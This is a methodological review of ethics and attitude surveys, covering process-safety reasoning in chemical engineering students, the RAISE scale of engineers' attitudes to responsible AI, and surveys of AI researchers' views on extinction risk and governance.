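Stransky and colleagues also compared one pair of similar prompts at each level. The game branches according to the player's choices, so not everyone saw every prompt.

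| Level | Students | Survey | Game | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 140 | 4.12 | 4.10 | .02 |
| Conventional | 126 | 4.74 | 4.29 | .75 |
| Postconventional | 37 | 4.78 | 4.08 | 1.30 |

The drop of .70 points on the postconventional pair is very large, at 1.3 standard deviations. But it comes from only a quarter of the students, and students' earlier choices in the game determined who was in that quarter.

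### Flattering answers and forecasting errors

Stransky and colleagues think that students recognized the survey as an ethics exercise and gave the answers they thought were right. Answering this way is social desirability bias. In the game, students had other things to worry about and may have forgotten that anyone was testing their ethics. The EPSRI seems more open to this bias than the DIT, because nearly all students would see that they ought to care about an explosion in a residential area, while the answers that earn points on the DIT are harder to identify.

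The paper's second explanation is behavioral forecasting error, which means mispredicting one's own behavior. It draws on work by Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, who study why people act against their own ethical standards. People predict that they will do the right thing, but when the moment comes they see the decision as one about time or money and overlook its ethical side. Afterwards they remember having acted ethically. The paper suggests that this may have happened before a 2013 explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana, which killed two people and injured 167. Staff there had changed the process configuration without completing the safety paperwork normally required for such a change.

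The paper barely distinguishes these two explanations, but they call for different remedies. An anonymous survey may draw more honest answers from students who would otherwise adjust them to look good, but it will not help students who wrongly predict their own behavior, because they already believe their answers. Similarly, a confidential survey might make staff at an AI company more candid without making them better at predicting what they would do before a product launch.

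Some results fit the idea that the survey answers were too flattering. Ratings of admirable considerations fell in the game, while ratings of self-interested (preconventional) ones rose by .22. In the matched pair, however, the preconventional ratings were almost identical. That result isn't decisive, because the example preconventional prompts concern personal safety and personal sacrifice in a storm, which few people would be embarrassed to care about. A prompt about a bonus would have been a better test.

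The ratings also don't measure behavior. In both settings, students reported how much a consideration mattered to them, and the study did not compare the actions they chose. A student could rate the neighborhood's safety lower in the game and still protect it every time.

### Other explanations for the difference

Even if the difference between the survey and the game is real, pressure may not have caused it. The students always took the survey first, and several weeks of classes in design, process safety or professional practice could have changed what they considered important before they played the game. Having half the students play the game first would have separated the effect of the game from the effect of time.

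The labels on the scales differed too. On the survey, 1 meant "no" importance, 3 meant "some" and 5 meant "great." In the game, the scale ran from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant," so 3 was presumably neutral. A student who thought a consideration mattered somewhat might choose 3 on the survey and 4 in the game. This difference in labels alone could raise the lower ratings in the game and narrow the gap between levels. The higher ratings had little room to rise, because the survey average for postconventional considerations was already 4.64 out of 5. Students also had many more prompts to answer in the game, and careless answers would mostly lower an average that high.

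The number of prompts also affects the comparison. The survey's four postconventional prompts all concerned the hurricane, while the game's 14 could appear during a fifteen-day story that also covers leaks and conflicts between employees. If some of those 14 concerned smaller hazards, their average would be lower even if nobody reasoned differently. Averaging over more prompts also tends to reduce the standard deviation, which makes the same difference in ratings a larger effect size. Preconventional and conventional ratings differed by .25 in both settings, but the effect size was .37 in the survey and .67 in the game.

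The matched prompts avoid the problem of unequal numbers, but their wording differed. The paper calls some of them "identical or near-identical," though one postconventional prompt concerns whether exploding tanks could damage the surrounding neighborhood, and its match says that an unattended plant could have "serious issues" affecting nearby communities. The paper lists the first as the game prompt and the second as the survey prompt, but it seems to have swapped its examples. The question about exploding tanks and the personal safety prompt, also listed as a game prompt, both appear in the *Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI)*. The prompts listed as survey prompts end by asking how relevant the issue is to the decision, which fits the game's scale.

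If the examples are swapped, the survey had the more alarming wording in both pairs where ratings fell. In the conventional pair, the survey prompt would be about coworkers being "injured or killed" in the hurricane, and the game prompt about employees getting hurt on unfamiliar equipment. Students could reasonably rate the hurricane prompt as more important in any setting, which is a serious problem for the study's strongest result. Giving a third group the game's prompts as an ordinary survey would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

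Finally, the researchers used only the hurricane dilemma, one of five in the EPSRI, because it most closely matched the game's story. When Stransky, Bassett and colleagues gave the EPSRI to 274 final-year students at eight institutions, 93 chose "can't decide" for the hurricane, compared with 12 to 27 for each of the other dilemmas. Both actions leave someone in danger, and the survey does not offer obvious alternatives such as emptying the tanks while the storm is still days away. The results might be different for the steam leak dilemma, where nearly all the students reached a decision.

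The paper discloses that the researchers and their universities own the game jointly with Filament Games, which developed it, and may profit from it. This doesn't make the data wrong, but it could have influenced how the researchers decided which prompts matched and what the difference meant. They concluded that the game gives "more realistic" answers, but the study has no evidence from real plants for this. Players know that nobody will get hurt, and the scoring rewards them for keeping all four meters up, so trading some safety for productivity may just be a good way to play. The study shows that ratings can change between a survey and a game, but not which ratings are closer to what the students would do at work.

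### How students and working engineers weigh safety

Students generally say that safety comes first. In *Revealing the Decision-Making Processes of Chemical Engineering Students in Process Safety Contexts*, Bodnar, Dringenberg and colleagues (2020) found that final-year students preferred to be "better safe than sorry" and seldom acknowledged complications. The conference version, *Revealing the Decision-Making Processes of ChE Students in Process Safety Contexts*, describes five students who thought aloud about seven scenarios.

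*Criteria Conundrum*, by Ritz, Stransky and colleagues, compared students' stated priorities with their choices in the simulation game *Contents Under Pressure*. In an interview, three male students ranked six criteria (safety, production, spending, time, leadership and relationships) by importance. They then played the game, and the researchers ranked the criteria again by how often each student's choices favored them. Safety came first in both rankings for two students. The third ranked safety second in the interview, but it came fourth in his play, behind relationships, production and leadership. In a survey straight after the game, he ranked safety first.

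That student's results fit the account of forecasting error well, including his flattering memory afterwards. Two of the three students, including him, said their play represented them better than their interview did. The game play is better evidence than the ratings because it involves choices, but three students are too few to show how common the pattern is. The count also depends on how often the game gives players a chance to favor each criterion.

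In *Navigating the Theory-to-Practice Gap*, Butler-Morton, Ritz and colleagues interviewed three practising engineers, two of them from the same company, and compared them with earlier groups of 3 and 14 students. All three engineers described safety as a value that cannot be reprioritized, but two said it competes with production and two said it competes with spending. One pointed out that the safest possible plant might be too expensive to run. The engineers also took relationships with colleagues into account, while the three students in the earlier pilot thought relationships would not affect their decisions.

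In a larger comparison in *Process Safety Judgments*, Butler-Morton and Bodnar (2026) asked 12 students and 15 practitioners to respond to five scenarios as if they were engineering managers. The researchers sorted 128 answers into three types. In a "none" answer, the person gives no real reason or falls back on a rule. In a "chosen" answer, they put one consideration ahead of others. In an "experienced" answer, they see a solution without ranking the considerations, often because they have dealt with something similar.

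| Group | People | None | Chosen | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 35.7% | 44.7% | 19.6% |
| All practitioners | 15 | 8.3% | 38.9% | 52.8% |
| Least experienced practitioners | 4 | 5.9% | 29.4% | 64.7% |
| Middle group | 3 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Experts | 8 | 0% | 42.5% | 57.5% |

The overall difference between students and practitioners is large, but it follows partly from how the answers were categorized. Drawing on past experience is one sign of an "experienced" answer, and practitioners have more of it. Among the practitioners, the share of "experienced" answers does not rise steadily with years of work, though the groups are tiny. Three of the scenarios were about an overtime form, a lunch invitation and a report deadline, which have little to do with chemical hazards. The practitioners also only said what they would do, so they too could have mispredicted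 their own behavior.

The answers themselves are more informative than the percentages. In one scenario, two employees are injured and the respondent must decide whether to keep production going overnight. A student chose the response that "put safety first," adding that a lawsuit would cost more than the lost profit. One practitioner would get the injured workers medical attention, then continue without them as long as nobody worked too many hours. Another said that starting up short-staffed is dangerous, so the company must find more people or accept the delay.

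The practitioners' answers are less absolute than the student's, but they include practical steps for protecting people. *From Theory to Practice* (Butler-Morton, 2026) similarly found that students had trouble identifying the role of time and profit in these decisions. *Faculty Perceptions of Process Safety Judgment Criteria* (Miskioğlu, Bodnar and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to students being taught that safety always comes first.

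This creates a problem for attitude scales. A student might strongly agree with a statement such as "Safety always comes before production," while an experienced engineer might agree only somewhat, after thinking of the times a plant has to balance the two. The student would get the higher score, even if the engineer were more likely to prevent an accident.

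## The RAISE scale of engineers' attitudes to responsible AI

The RAISE scale (Responsible AI Attitudes Specific to Engineering) is a 15-item questionnaire about how engineers think they should behave when they work with AI. Six researchers at four German universities published it in January 2026 in *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering* (Mirsch, Knoth et al., 2026). They argue that tests of engineers' moral reasoning, such as the EERI, are not specific to AI, while existing scales of attitudes to AI ethics are too general for engineering, and they designed RAISE to fill that gap.

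Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the ratings of negative statements, then average the ratings in each of three subscales. The table paraphrases one statement from each subscale.

| Subscale | Items | Example | Average | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm | 7 | I would order an external audit when I use AI in work that affects the public | 3.95 | .69 |
| Transparency | 3 | The AI systems I use need not explain their outcomes (reversed) | 4.10 | .77 |
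| Privacy | 5 | Privacy training is essential before I work with AI | 3.90 | .67 or .71 |

### From 54 items to 31

RAISE started from a scale that Jang, Choi and Kim published in 2022, which has five dimensions: fairness, transparency, privacy, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). The evidence for that scale came from 1,076 Korean university students, according to *Evaluation of attitudes of university students towards artificial intelligence*, so it was not intended for engineers or AI developers.

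Mirsch and colleagues kept the five dimensions and wrote more items for each. For fairness, they borrowed the distinction between fair outcomes and fair procedures from research on workplace justice. For non-maleficence, they considered military use, hacking, and the loss of skills from relying too much on AI. Responsibility included a duty to anticipate harm and keep people in control, as well as accountability afterwards. The first draft had 54 items.

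| Stage | Fairness | Transparency | Non-maleficence | Privacy | Responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 18 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 54 |
| After first expert panel | 18 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 52 |
| After second expert panel | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 37 |
| After student review | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 31 |
| After removing weak items | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Twelve experts rated the first draft for relevance and clarity, and the team revised it mainly in response to their comments. Nine other experts then rated the new version. This time the team kept an item only if at least seven of the nine judged it relevant, and reworded relevant items that were unclear. Five of the 21 experts gave their profession as practitioner and one as consultant, while most of the others were researchers.

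Next, 22 engineering students in a seminar on innovation and diversity at RWTH Aachen University tried the scale, and 21 discussed it item by item. They looked for statements that hinted at a right answer and for items where the answers clustered at one end. Six more items were then removed. Working engineers did not do an equivalent review, although the scale is meant for them too. An engineer who had commissioned an external audit, for example, might have asked what the audit would cover and who would pay for it.

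### From five dimensions to three

The team recruited people for the main survey through 21 German universities and professional networks. After data cleaning, 235 respondents remained. Of these, 140 were students, interns or apprentices, and 88 were employed or self-employed. Their average age was 26. Respondents could name several fields, and 61 named one related to information technology. The paper does not report how many had ever built an AI system.

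The team checked for social desirability bias when cleaning the data. Respondents had answered four yes-or-no questions designed to identify people who present themselves too favorably, and the team excluded 38 who gave the flattering answer to at least three. Few of the student instruments had such a check. However, it identifies people who flatter themselves in general, so it may miss an engineer who is frank about everyday failings but exaggerates a concern for privacy.

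Confirmatory factor analysis then produced a series of models:

| Model | Items | Factors | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five dimensions | 31 | 5 | .661 | .068 |
| Weak items removed, three dimensions merged | 20 | 3 | .760 | .080 |
| Final | 15 | 3 | .917 | .052 |

The original model's CFI was far below the acceptable level. Many items had loadings below .40, so the factor accounted for less than 16% of the variation in answers to each of them. The team removed 11 items for this reason, six of them about fairness.

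The five-factor model still did not work with the remaining 20 items. The estimated correlations between its factors could not all be true at once, and fairness correlated almost perfectly with non-maleficence (.954) and responsibility (.985). A person's standing on fairness therefore almost completely determined their standing on the other two, so the factors could not be separated statistically. Mirsch and colleagues merged the three into a single factor called do-no-harm.

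They suggest, sensibly, that the items overlap because they all concern preventing harm or taking responsibility for it. But fairness had only two items left by then, so the correlations are weak evidence about how engineers think about fairness in general. The merger also changed what the scale covers. None of the seven final do-no-harm items mentions discrimination or biased data, so an engineer who sees nothing wrong with a hiring model that rejects more women could get the top score.

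The merged model had a better CFI than the original but a slightly worse RMSEA. To improve the fit, the team used modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if one of the model's restrictions were relaxed, such as the rule that each item reflects only one factor. They removed items that repeated others or belonged to more than one factor, and moved some items to a factor they fitted better when this made theoretical sense. The CFI rose to .917, above the team's chosen minimum of .90 but below the stricter threshold of .95.

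### Why the final model needs a fresh sample

The final model fits partly because the researchers chose its items to fit the responses of these 235 people. In a sample of that size, a correlation between two items can easily be .13 too high or too low by chance. Twenty items form 190 pairs, so about ten pairs would be off by more than that even if the model were exactly right. Modification indices point to the largest mismatches between the model and the data, whether they come from a badly written item or from chance. Removing the items involved improves the fit in this sample either way, but the improvement will appear again in new data only if the items were badly written.

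The EERI had the same problem, but it is more severe in RAISE. The EERI analysis removed 16 of 72 items and kept the three-part theory, whereas the RAISE analysis removed 16 of 31 items and two of the five dimensions. Mirsch and colleagues acknowledge that the changes to RAISE made their analysis partly exploratory, and they recommend testing the scale on an independent sample.

Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, surveyed 920 Chinese undergraduates with a translated scale of general attitudes to AI, and split the data between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. The RAISE sample was too small to split this way. Half of it would have had fewer than four respondents for each of the 31 items, so the RAISE team would have needed a second survey for the confirmatory analysis.

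If the 15 items again form three factors with a CFI around .90 in a new sample, the structure is probably real. The CFI might instead fall well below .90, or fairness might separate from responsibility once there are enough fairness items. Testing whether the structure holds for AI developers would require a sample of AI developers, since a second group of mechanical engineering students would only confirm it for people like the first group.

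### Reliability and the wording of the items

Mirsch and colleagues report two reliabilities for the privacy subscale, .71 in a table and .67 in the text. Applying the omega formula to their published loadings gives .67, so the lower figure is probably correct. If so, two of the three subscales fall just short of the usual minimum of .70 for comparing groups, though the team accepts values down to .60.

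The do-no-harm subscale's reliability of .69 is low for seven items. On average, the factor explains only about a quarter of the variation in each item. One item, about checking whether other people use the same AI systems for harm, has a loading of .373, below the cutoff used earlier to drop 11 items. This weak consistency makes sense after the merger, because the subscale now covers actions ranging from consulting the public to hiring auditors.

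Transparency has the highest reliability with the fewest items, but this may be partly because of how the items are worded. All three are negative statements, so a respondent must disagree with them to score high, whereas all seven do-no-harm items are positive. Someone who tends to agree with everything would therefore score high on do-no-harm and low on transparency, and so would someone who misses the word "not." Habits like these make the three transparency items correlate with each other and separate them from the rest. Adding a few positively worded transparency items would show how much of the factor reflects attitudes to transparency rather than wording.

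### High averages and small differences

The subscale averages are all close to 4 out of 5. Respondents agreed most with a promise to use AI only for good (4.29), which few people would refuse to make. They agreed least with checking for harmful uses by others (3.46) and ordering external audits (3.64), two of the more specific commitments on the scale. Agreement was high even for two items about accepting more cost in order to assess consequences or consider public concerns (both 4.19). However, the cost is unspecified and respondents don't have to bear it, so it is easy to agree to.

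Students and practitioners gave similar answers:

| Subscale | Students (140) | Practitioners (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Transparency | 4.22 | 3.99 |
| Privacy | 3.91 | 3.89 |

The difference between students and practitioners on transparency was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests (p = .029) but not after. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to .45 points, so students may still care noticeably more about transparency than practitioners do, or hardly more. On the other two subscales, the groups are unlikely to differ by more than about .2 points in either direction. Women scored slightly higher than men on all three subscales, and mechanical engineers slightly higher than civil engineers and people in computing, but none of these differences was reliable.

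Attitudes to responsible AI were almost unrelated to knowledge. Their correlations with AI literacy ranged from −.06 to −.03, and with knowledge of engineering ethics from .04 to .10. The only significant correlation was .17, between knowing about privacy principles and caring about privacy. Mirsch and colleagues conclude that knowing what is ethical and valuing it are separate, and that training in engineering ethics may not improve attitudes to AI.

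That conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Respondents rated their own knowledge, using a single question for engineering ethics, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Unreliable scores and averages near the top of the scale also weaken correlations. A knowledge test with right and wrong answers would have been a better check.

The near-zero correlations suggest that RAISE isn't just measuring how much people think they know. But the study did not compare RAISE scores with another measure of responsibility or with anything the respondents had done. The case for the scale therefore rests on expert and student review and the factor analysis.

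### The claim of measurement invariance

Mirsch and colleagues write that RAISE shows measurement invariance across demographic groups, but their evidence is that the groups had similar average scores. They compared the groups using standard tests such as t-tests, and fitted the factor model only to all 235 people together. Evidence of invariance between students and practitioners would be valuable to anyone who wants to compare AI developers with students.

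Similar averages do not establish invariance. Suppose practitioners feel more responsible for harm than students, by the equivalent of .3 points. Suppose also that, at any given level of responsibility, they rate items about audits and public consultation .3 points lower because they know how much work these involve. The two groups would have identical averages on those items, even though the items work differently in each group. Averages can also differ when invariance holds. Women, for example, may care more about privacy than men and score higher, while every item works the same way for both.

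A proper test uses multi-group factor analysis to check whether the items have the same loadings and intercepts in both groups. Li and colleagues did this across gender and academic discipline. Mirsch and colleagues also say that their model showed "configural stability," but even configural invariance, the weakest level, requires fitting the model in each group. Invariance for RAISE is untested, and a test with only 88 practitioners and 56 women would have had little power to detect problems.

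### Questions for users of AI

Ten of the 15 items refer explicitly to using AI, in phrases such as "AI systems that I use in my engineering work" and "When using AI systems in engineering tasks that affect the public." The other five concern trusting AI systems, tracing their reasoning, running them on personal data, taking privacy training and following security guidelines. No item mentions designing, training or testing a model, or deciding whether to release one.

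This suits most engineers, who are more likely to buy an AI tool than to build one. The paper describes itself as part of a shift in AI ethics from creating ethical AI to using AI ethically. But an AI developer would have trouble with some of the questions. A person who trains a chatbot and is asked about "AI systems that I use" may think of the coding assistant on their own screen. They could reasonably give high ratings for the care they take with that assistant, and the score would not show how much care they take with the chatbot.

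No item measures how likely respondents think a harm is, either. The do-no-harm subscale covers the other three of the four parts of a safety attitude and averages them together. One item is about what respondents find important, another about what they feel is their responsibility, and a third about whether they would order an audit. Two engineers with the same score could therefore endorse different parts, and could also hold opposite views of the danger.

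Mirsch and colleagues say that the scale measures moral orientation, meaning what people believe should matter, but not the ability to work through a real dilemma or the willingness to act. They suggest that companies could use it to plan training, but warn against using it alone to judge anyone's "ethical maturity or professional integrity." They also expect moral orientation to be more open to social desirability bias than moral reasoning is, because most people know what they are supposed to believe.

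One way around these limits is to combine a rating scale with a task. *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics for assessing moral-value reasoning* describes a university AI ethics study in which students rated their own ethical awareness on eight items, took a knowledge test, and wrote answers to ethical problems for experts to score. This combination can show whether people who rate their own awareness highly also notice problems in a case. It takes much longer to score than RAISE, so it may be practical for a few dozen developers but not for several thousand.

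### Other scales for AI ethics

Most of the recent scales are for students or for people who use AI. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 730 university students about their awareness of AI ethics, critical evaluation of AI and interest in AI for social good. *Developing and validating an artificial intelligence ethical awareness scale* (2025) also covers secondary school students, and *Construction and validation of the AI Ethics Scale in language research* presents a scale for researchers who use AI to study language. *An Investigation of University Students' Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports a survey of 355 engineering and education students, using a scale with RAISE's original five dimensions, and interviews with 23. Two other instruments are for groups closer to AI developers and include questions about what people do.

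The first scale is for people who research and build medical AI in China. *Development, Reliability, and Structural Validity of the Scale for Knowledge, Attitude* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents 23 items about knowledge of ethics, attitudes to it, and how often respondents put it into practice. The team selected the items with one survey of 269 people and tested the structure with another of 470, about a quarter of whom were AI engineers. The final model had a CFI of .949 after the team adjusted it to improve the fit. They recruited by asking participants to invite colleagues, so the sample may overrepresent a few connected groups.

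Attitudes averaged 4.0 out of 5, almost the same as in RAISE. Practice averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The averages aren't directly comparable because one scale measures agreement and the other frequency, but they show that a group can strongly endorse ethical principles while reporting that it applies them only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship between attitude and practice as weak. If RAISE respondents are similar, we can learn little about how they work from their scores near 4.

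The same study shows how item selection can make a scale blander. Zhang and colleagues dropped five items that correlated too weakly with the rest. Experts had considered these good questions because the answers were uncertain and people might speak freely. Such items tend to fail the statistical test because people who agree on everything else disagree about them. The six remaining attitude items have an alpha of .935, which implies an average correlation of about .71, so they may be close to restatements of one another. A researcher interested in disagreements among AI developers might prefer to keep some of the discarded questions and report them individually.

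The other instrument, the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index, is for computing students and professionals. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) explored its structure with 474 people in the United States, dropped weak items, and tested the result on 464 others about three weeks later. RAISE lacks this two-sample check. The final model met their standards for fit. Four of the five subscales had alphas from .79 to .89, and the fifth, on valuing the perspectives of marginalized groups, had an alpha of .63.

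Two of its subscales have no counterpart in RAISE. Personal effectiveness is confidence that one can discuss ethical issues and uphold standards, and system responsiveness is the belief that workplaces listen when employees raise concerns. A third subscale, techno-solutionism, measures faith in technical fixes with statements such as "With enough resources, computing technologies can solve any problem." It emerged unexpectedly when several reverse-scored items from different planned subscales merged, which may reflect the same wording problem as in RAISE's transparency subscale. People with more faith in technical fixes also tended to think that workplaces are responsive (r = .44). Padiyath and colleagues suggest that general optimism may explain this, but a habit of agreeing with statements would also produce the correlation.

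Of the 278 people in the analysis who had worked in the industry, 132 had come across something that raised ethical concerns. This group placed slightly more value on ethics training and on marginalized perspectives than the rest. Within it, those who had acted on their concerns, for example by talking to a manager or refusing to work on a project, scored higher on personal effectiveness and system responsiveness.

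Padiyath and colleagues call these last two relationships strong, but the standardized coefficients were only .16 and .21. They also describe the result as evidence that the index predicts ethical behavior, although respondents were reporting their own past behavior. Someone who raised a concern and got a good response would naturally come to feel effective and think that workplaces respond to concerns. Even so, this is more evidence about conduct than exists for RAISE. Surveying the same people a year later would show whether high scorers are more likely to speak up.

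The questions about the workplace may prove as useful as those about the individual. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study which found that engineers are aware of AI's ethical risks, but that workplace culture prevents them from acting. The researchers call for changes in how projects run from day to day, including how people raise concerns, who has to deal with them, and whether employers reward careful testing. They plan a larger survey of engineers to test these findings. Engineers in such a workplace could score high on RAISE, but their scores would not show what was stopping them from acting.

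## Surveys of what AI researchers and developers think about risk

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely AI is to cause serious harm, which RAISE and the student instruments do not ask. Their designers wanted to know what the field as a whole thinks, not to score individuals. The surveys mostly ask one question on each topic and report how many people gave each answer, so a result can depend heavily on how that question is worded.

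### Machine-learning researchers on governance

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team emailed 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

Respondents rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" 13 issues over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Nearly all the issues averaged around 2.5. The exception was the risk from competition between the United States and China over AI, which averaged 1.8 among researchers and 2.5 among the American public. Researchers may think this risk is small, or, as the team points out, they may take it seriously but doubt that companies and governments can reduce it by careful management.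 Researchers with either view could give the same low rating, so this one question cannot distinguish between them.

The 2019 survey's best-known result is that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The 2016 definition of AI safety covered research aimed mainly at minimizing risks, while the 2019 definition also mentioned making systems more robust and trustworthy, which almost any engineer would support. However, later surveys used the 2016 definition and found 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so the new wording probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

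Zhang and colleagues also asked about intentions. Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Most of them had never faced this situation, so their predictions are open to the forecasting errors the process-safety researchers described. There is some evidence that AI developers act on such views. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US military, and Google did not renew the contract, although signing a petition requires much less sacrifice than resigning.

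The survey represents academics better than people in industry. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and the sampling method misses people who build products and rarely publish.

### Four questions about human extinction

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, led the 2016 survey and similar ones in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited. For 2023, the team expanded from two publication venues to six, wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and received 2,778 responses (15%). In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey described the 2024 results as "coming soon," but none seem to have been published yet.

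In 2023, each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The three questions differed in the cause or the time limit. In a fourth question, all respondents were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)."

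| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

(One passage of the paper gives the first three percentages as the share who answered "greater than" 10%. That cannot be right for the third question, because 51% of people cannot be above a median of 10%.)

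The third question had the higher median, but it should have had the lower one. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people received the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but as a group they were inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

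The medians make the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can double the median. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so there may be a small real effect.

The format of the answer may have mattered more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first question and 9% for the fourth. The fourth should have produced a higher number, because it assumes that very powerful AI will exist and covers any extremely bad outcome. But it asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, which makes them leave room for the good and neutral ones and probably lowered some of the highest answers.

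The 2026 paper also shows the risk of borrowing a question. Its researchers adapted the first question for the audience of a public event at Harvard, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%. They think the large gap between this audience and the AI researchers probably reflects several differences: the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added phrase about AI being "unimpeded," the answers were ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

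Wording affected answers about timing even more. Respondents asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The second group had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

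Half of the 2023 respondents also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Criticism of the framing, funding and participation

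Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected AI researchers' objections to the survey behind those headlines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to the assumption that machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

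Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to only one of the four questions in the table, and that question produced the lowest share of high answers, so the assumption probably did not inflate the headline figure. Van Erven's objection is partly about how useful the answers are, and that part is strong. Someone who says 5% may be thinking of engineered viruses, a war or a gradual loss of influence over events, and each would call for different precautions. AI Impacts itself lists this as a weakness. It adds that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, so headlines about AI wiping out humanity go further than the question did.

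Critics also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has had other backers in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please funders, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Funders can influence which questions are asked more easily than how thousands of respondents answer them. The questions and anonymized data are public, so critics can check the wording.

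Low participation is a harder problem, because worried researchers may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress." Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. AI Impacts also found the same 5% median among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

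That check is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. But it also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, which suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses. Grace and colleagues agree that the forecasts are unreliable, but argue that the survey is still useful because it disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 5%.

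In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a larger survey from University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate, which they describe as dominated by a few powerful voices, represents the field. Ananya Karanam, one of the team, says they asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and describes the answers as "a very different story" from the warnings about existential threats in the news.

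The two surveys do not necessarily contradict each other. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked directly, yet name disinformation as their greatest worry because they see it every day. Reasoning tests and interviews differ in much the same way, because people recognize considerations on a list that they would not have raised themselves. AI Impacts says that the London survey had a response rate of only 4% and that the survey's report does not describe any efforts to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts is comparing a rival survey with its own, but such a low response rate is still a serious weakness.

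### AI as a tool or as an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements he had developed from objections AI researchers raised in earlier interviews. They also rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning.

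Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

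The evidence for these worldviews is correlations between statements. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least .25 and statistically significant. The correlations show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that the experts fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if most people were near the middle and only a few held either view in full. The average answers to all three "tool" statements were close to the midpoint.

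Many people also seem to have mixed views. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. A researcher could test whether there are two camps by adding up each person's answers and checking whether the totals form two separate peaks.

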